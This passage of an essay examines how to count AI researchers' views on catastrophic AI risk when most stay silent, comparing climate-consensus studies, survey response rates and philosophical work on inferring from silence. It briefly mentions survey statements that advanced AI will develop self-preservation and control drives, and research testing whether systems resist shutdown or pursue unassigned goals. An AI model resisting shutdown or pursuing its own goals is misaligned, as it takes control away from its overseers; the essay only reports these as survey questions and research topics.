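Silence could also hide the opposite opinion. At a company whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe, an employee who thinks the danger absurd may prefer not to say so. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI, which is some evidence that such people exist in the industry. A confidential survey of all staff at these companies, with an "I don't know" option, could measure how common each kind of silence is and test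 Marks's claim about seniority.

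## Whether the climate rule can be applied to AI researchers

Cook and colleagues had three good reasons to leave the two-thirds of abstracts that stated no position out of the 97 per cent figure. They could explain why an author who agreed that humans are causing global warming might not say so in an abstract, they had asked some of the authors who stated no position what their papers said, and other climate scientists had investigated the causes of warming directly. An analyst who wants to leave AI researchers with no stated position out of a count needs an equivalent of each reason.

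### Whether researchers who agree would stay quiet

Climate scientists don't keep restating a settled point, so an abstract about soil can omit the cause of warming even if its author has no doubt about it. Similarly, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has no reason to mention it in a paper on image compression, and a specialist writing for other safety researchers may take the danger for granted.

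But the explanation works only if the question is settled, and AI researchers are far from agreement. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field's respondents were split too. Of those who answered, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, while 37 per cent agreed that future systems will be tools without goals of their own. Forty-two per cent thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Researchers in a field this divided can't assume that their readers share their view.

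The same explanation could also account for silence if nearly all AI researchers thought the danger negligible, because they would regard that as settled and leave it out of their papers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Either group might have seen no need to repeat its opinion in print.

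An analyst therefore can't infer anything from researchers' silence without already knowing what most of them think, which is what the count was supposed to find out. In the climate case, the papers that took a position gave analysts a basis for judging this, because 97 per cent of those papers agreed. AI researchers' stated answers are divided much more evenly, so they provide a weaker basis.

### Whether anyone has checked what silent researchers think

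Cook and colleagues could check their ratings of abstracts that stated no position against ratings from the scientists who wrote the papers. The nearest equivalent for AI is the group of ESPAI respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, but everyone in that group had agreed to take the survey.

In 2012–2013, Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey, and the groups replied at very different rates. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs, then to give the probability that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

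| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with higher response rates also gave higher probabilities. The Oxford group made up a fifth of the people invited but two-fifths of the responses, so it had a large effect on the published average of 18 per cent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average to about 12 per cent.

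This doesn't prove that worried people reply more often. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so attendees knew who was asking, and people who travel to a conference on general intelligence may well hold different beliefs from other AI researchers. Nobody knows how the people in any group who didn't reply would have answered. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 ESPAI had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one but the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome, which is some evidence that worried people don't reply more often.

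The climate check was also weak, since only 14 per cent of authors replied, but a result as lopsided as 97 per cent can hold despite a weak check. If authors were in fact evenly split, those who endorsed human-caused warming would have to have been 33 times as likely to state a position as the others to produce that figure. In a survey where 51 per cent of the AI researchers who reply give at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the majority would disappear if researchers with that view were only 1.04 times as likely to reply as the others.

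### Whether research has addressed the claim

The ecologist writing about fish could rely on climatologists because they had studied the cause of warming and largely agreed on it. An image compression expert who wanted to rely on specialists in catastrophic AI risk would have to choose between them, because they disagree.

Catastrophic risk from AI is also harder to study than climate change. Climatologists were explaining warming that had already happened, whereas the claim about AI concerns systems nobody has built and an outcome with no past cases. Müller and Bostrom concede that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made.

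AI researchers can still defer to specialists on catastrophic risk. Researchers can test whether today's systems resist being shut down or pursue goals that nobody gave them, and a specialist who follows that work has better grounds for an opinion than someone who doesn't. The climate consensus also involved judgement, but climate scientists had mostly reached the same answer. In AI, a silent researcher who trusts the specialists could end up on either side, depending on which ones she trusts.

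The comparison with climate studies gives an analyst good reason to report the views of only those AI researchers who have stated them, but very little reason to assume that the others would have answered in the same proportions.

### Reasons for an AI researcher's silence

Most reasons for silence would bias a count, but not all in the same direction.

| Reason for silence | Likely answer if asked | Effect of leaving these people out |
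|---|---|---|
| Has never considered the risk | None, until someone asks | The result seems to cover more people than it does |
| Thinks it lies outside their field | Could be anything, or "I don't know" | Direction unknown |
| Thinks it too unlikely to mention | A low probability | Makes researchers look more worried than they are |
| Agrees but sees no occasion to say so | A high probability | Makes them look less worried |
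| Fears a cost | Depends on who would object | Could do either |

In the whole-sample share, all researchers with no stated position count as unworried. This is right for those who think the risk is too unlikely to mention, but wrong for those who think it is real and haven't said so. In the non-rejection share, they all count as worried, which misclassifies the first group instead. Both measures misclassify researchers who have never considered the risk.

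Some researchers may state no position because they think the risk is outside their field. Tol argued that a tax expert's opinion on the physics of warming is irrelevant, and an analyst could say the same of an image compression specialist's opinion on catastrophic risk. That argument would justify excluding the specialist even if she had a firm view. To be consistent, the analyst would also have to exclude such people when they reply, and Grace and colleagues surveyed many researchers whose work has no bearing on catastrophe.

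Researchers who think the risk too unlikely to mention are probably a bigger problem for counts in AI than in climate science. A climate scientist with evidence against human-caused warming has a discovery to publish, and Powell thought that this would make dissenters speak up. An AI researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction usually has no such discovery and can simply work on something else, as the 42 per cent in Field's survey who think general intelligence is too far away might do. Some critics, such as LeCun, do argue the point in public, but it isn't safe to assume that most researchers who stay silent agree that the risk is real.

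A researcher at a company that talks constantly about catastrophe may be afraid to express doubts, and a doctoral student whose supervisor finds the subject embarrassing may be afraid to express worry.

### One survey, three percentages

Suppose a team invites 1,000 AI researchers to a survey and 150 reply. Sixty of them (40 per cent) put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and the other 90 put it lower. The table gives the three shares for the claim that the chance is at least 10 per cent, and for the claim that it is lower.

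| Rule | Chance is at least 10 per cent | Chance is below 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated-position share | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |
| Whole-sample share | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% |
| Non-rejection share | 910 ÷ 1,000 = 91% | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |

A campaigner who wants people to worry could announce that 91 per cent of the researchers did not put the chance below 10 per cent. An opponent could reply that only 6 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Both statements are true, but each would mislead most readers, because 850 of the researchers said nothing about the chance. Those 850 are among the 910 counted in the first statement and the 940 left out of the second.

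A low response rate makes both sides' figures look stronger, even though fewer researchers have answered. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences, in which 6.2 per cent of the AI researchers who received an invitation ended up in the sample. If only 6.2 per cent had answered the imaginary survey, and the proportion of respondents who were worried had stayed the same, the opponent's figure would fall from 6 to 2.5 per cent and the campaigner's would rise from 91 to 96 per cent.

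The 40 per cent figure is the most informative of the three, but it is misleading if applied to all AI researchers rather than only those who replied. Suppose that, of the 850 who didn't reply, 595 have no view, 170 think the danger too small to mention and 85 are worried but have had no occasion to say so. Including those who replied, 145 of the 405 researchers with a view are then worried, or 36 per cent. If the last two groups swap sizes, the team still receives the same 150 replies, but the number of worried researchers rises to 230, or 57 per cent of those with a view.

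### When silence is evidence

Philosophers have studied two ways of drawing a conclusion from silence, and people who count experts often mix them up. The first is to reason, "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Sanford Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives the example of a sports fan who worries that the team will trade its star player, and who can reasonably conclude from the lack of news that it hasn't done so yet. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, but the fall was real and had attracted little coverage.

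*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five conditions that Goldberg sets for this kind of reasoning. Roughly, the conditions are that a source covers the subject, the source reliably finds and reports such facts, enough time has passed for a report, none has come, and a report would have reached the listener. The fan meets all five, but the friend did not, because the newspapers he relied on tended not to report slow improvements.

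Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies the idea to expert opinion. Another philosopher, Hrishikesh Joshi, had argued that the public can trust experts only if they visibly answer even bad objections. Levy thinks this asks too much, and that a layperson can dismiss an unanswered objection if experts would have addressed it if it deserved an answer, they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and news of the change would have spread.

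Levy uses an example from climate science to show where this reasoning stops working. Suppose a video claims that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, when the IPCC's range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss the claim on the grounds that he would have heard about the change, because such a small revision would never make the news. He can use that reasoning to dismiss a claim that scientists have abandoned the broad outline of climate science.

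A sounder version of Powell's argument about career-making discoveries is that many research groups study the climate, they have had decades to find a fatal flaw in the accepted explanation, and the world's press would have reported one. The lack of such a report is good evidence that humans are warming the planet. It is weaker evidence about the beliefs of any particular scientist whose paper states no position, and those beliefs are what Powell was trying to count.

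This reasoning doesn't hold for AI. Not having heard that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe is weak evidence that they don't, because few teams ask them and the latest published ESPAI round is three years old. A large change of opinion in either direction could have gone unreported. Staff at AI companies may also have signed confidentiality agreements. No source could reliably have established whether future systems will cause a catastrophe, so the public can learn very little from the absence of proof either way.

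The other inference is that people who don't object agree. Goldberg defends a limited form of this inference in *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction*. If somebody makes an assertion in a conversation and a listener says nothing, the others may presume that the listener accepts it, unless they have reason to think otherwise. A listener who rejects the assertion is under some pressure to show it.

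*Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber 2024) uses two fans of the band Queen to illustrate the claim in Goldberg's 2020 book that a speaker may presume a silent listener hasn't rejected what was said. Charly says that "Killer Queen" was the band's best-selling single, but Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody". If Burcu says nothing, Charly may presume that she hasn't rejected his claim, since conversation is a joint activity and silent disagreement would mislead him. Goldberg's evidence includes proverbs in ten languages that equate silence with consent, and organisations that treat a proposal as approved if nobody objects. The presumption doesn't hold in many circumstances, such as when the listener is one of a huge crowd, objecting would be burdensome or improper, or the matter is too trivial.

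Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks such exceptions are the normal case. Working from an earlier draft of Goldberg's work, she gives five reasons why people who disagree say nothing. Some save their objections for when they will matter, as parents do with teenagers. Some lack the status or power to object safely, and others are discouraged by their temperament or culture. Some use silence to express disapproval, which it can do as easily as it expresses assent. Others are tired, busy or thinking about something else. These reasons vary widely and other people usually can't see which one applies, so Lackey doubts that anyone can generally infer anything from silence.

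In a chapter called *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg answers that a presumption of agreement can exist even where oppression often overrides it. Goldberg adds that this presumption helps explain why silencing people wrongs them, because others then treat them as having agreed. *Speech in non-ideal conditions* (Tanesini, 2023) examines how such a norm can itself promote silencing. Klieber would drop the general rule and interpret each silence in its context.

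An analyst counting experts doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Goldberg's rule wouldn't cover these silences even if he were right. A scientific abstract isn't a reply to someone who has just asserted that humans are warming the planet. Klieber takes Goldberg to mean literal silence, not speaking while leaving something out, which is what the radar paper does. A survey invitation asks for a reply but asserts nothing about catastrophe, so a researcher who deletes it hasn't passed up a chance to disagree.

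Public warnings are at least assertions, but they reach a large public audience. Zeteo's copy of Jacob Coxon's post about the people building AI shows 24.1 million views and about 1,320 replies, or roughly one reply per 18,000 views. It would be absurd to count everyone who saw the post without replying as agreeing with him.

The presumption is strongest in a small meeting. If a researcher at an AI company tells six colleagues that their work could kill everyone and none of them objects, their silence is some evidence that they don't find the idea ridiculous. Lackey argues that people with more authority have a stronger duty to object, as a paediatrician does when someone spreads falsehoods about vaccines. A senior scientist's silence in that meeting is therefore better evidence than a new recruit's, particularly if the speaker is the recruit's manager.

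### Answers formed on the spot

Surveys can collect answers from people who have not stated a position, but analysts disagree about how much weight those answers deserve. One argument for giving them less weight draws on what respondents reported about themselves. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the second-highest option included the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". This implies that people who chose a lower option did not yet have their own views, though they still had to give probabilities.

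Some AI researchers may have no belief that corresponds to a probability of extinction, so they might answer 5 per cent on Monday and 1 per cent on Friday without having changed their minds.

Giving these answers less weight can change a result a good deal. Suppose that 100 of the 150 respondents in the imaginary survey had hardly thought about the subject, and 35 of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The other 50 had thought about it at length, and 25 of them gave at least that chance. The share of respondents giving at least a 10 per cent chance is 40 per cent if everyone counts equally, 42.5 per cent if the first group gets half weight, and 50 per cent if that group is left out.

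One objection to leaving these answers out is that it favours people who took up the subject because they were worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that audience members at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before hearing the speakers, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar ESPAI question. Interest in the subject can't explain the whole gap, because the audience weren't all AI researchers, the wording and answer format differed, and the event took place more than two years after the survey. But hardly anyone would take that audience as a fair sample of considered opinion. Similarly, polling only specialists in the philosophy of religion wouldn't settle whether God exists, since most of them believe in God and most philosophers don't.

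Leaving out unconsidered answers therefore keeps guesses from distorting the count, but distorts it in another way by excluding the people least likely to have a personal stake in the answer.

Having randomly chosen researchers think about the question would better separate the effect of thought from that of prior interest. Field came close to this by randomly assigning respondents one of four readings and asking how much they agreed with the same nine statements before and afterwards. Three of the readings warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject. Because no reading argued against the danger, the design was better suited to testing persuasion than to showing what researchers would conclude after hearing both sides. A fairer version would pay a random sample to spend a day on the best arguments from each side. Until someone does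 that, considered and unconsidered answers should appear in separate rows so that readers can decide how to weigh them.

### How to report a count

Anyone who publishes a count should report the size of every group, including the people who said nothing. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 90 per cent chance that machines able to do most human jobs exist, and 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". The averages leave out those 28, even though "never" is a firm position. Because the paper reports their number, readers can tell that the published median of 2075 would be later if they were included.

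Any percentage of AI researchers who agree with a claim has to appear with the claim itself and the threshold for counting someone as agreeing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result can't be used as a count of those who think catastrophe is likely, because a researcher could want a slowdown out of concern about jobs or misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent.

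A fair summary of the imaginary survey would be that 1,000 researchers were invited, 60 put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, 90 put it lower and 850 did not answer. Worried researchers made up 40 per cent of those who replied and could make up between 6 and 91 per cent of those invited.

Bounds that wide are valid but not very useful. The team could narrow them by following up a random sample of the non-respondents. Suppose it picks 100 of the 850 at random, offers them far more money, telephones them, and gets answers from 70. If 28 of those give at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, then between 28 and 58 of the 100 hold that view, depending on the 30 who still refuse. The share of all 1,000 researchers who hold it is then between about 30 and 55 per cent, instead of between 6 and 91. Sampling error could move either end by about eight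 percentage points.

The follow-up works only if most of the chosen people answer. If they replied at the rate Müller and Bostrom got, three out of 28, the hypothetical team's range would narrow only from 85 points to 76. The team would therefore do better to spend its money on persuading a hundred reluctant researchers to answer than on emailing another twenty thousand.
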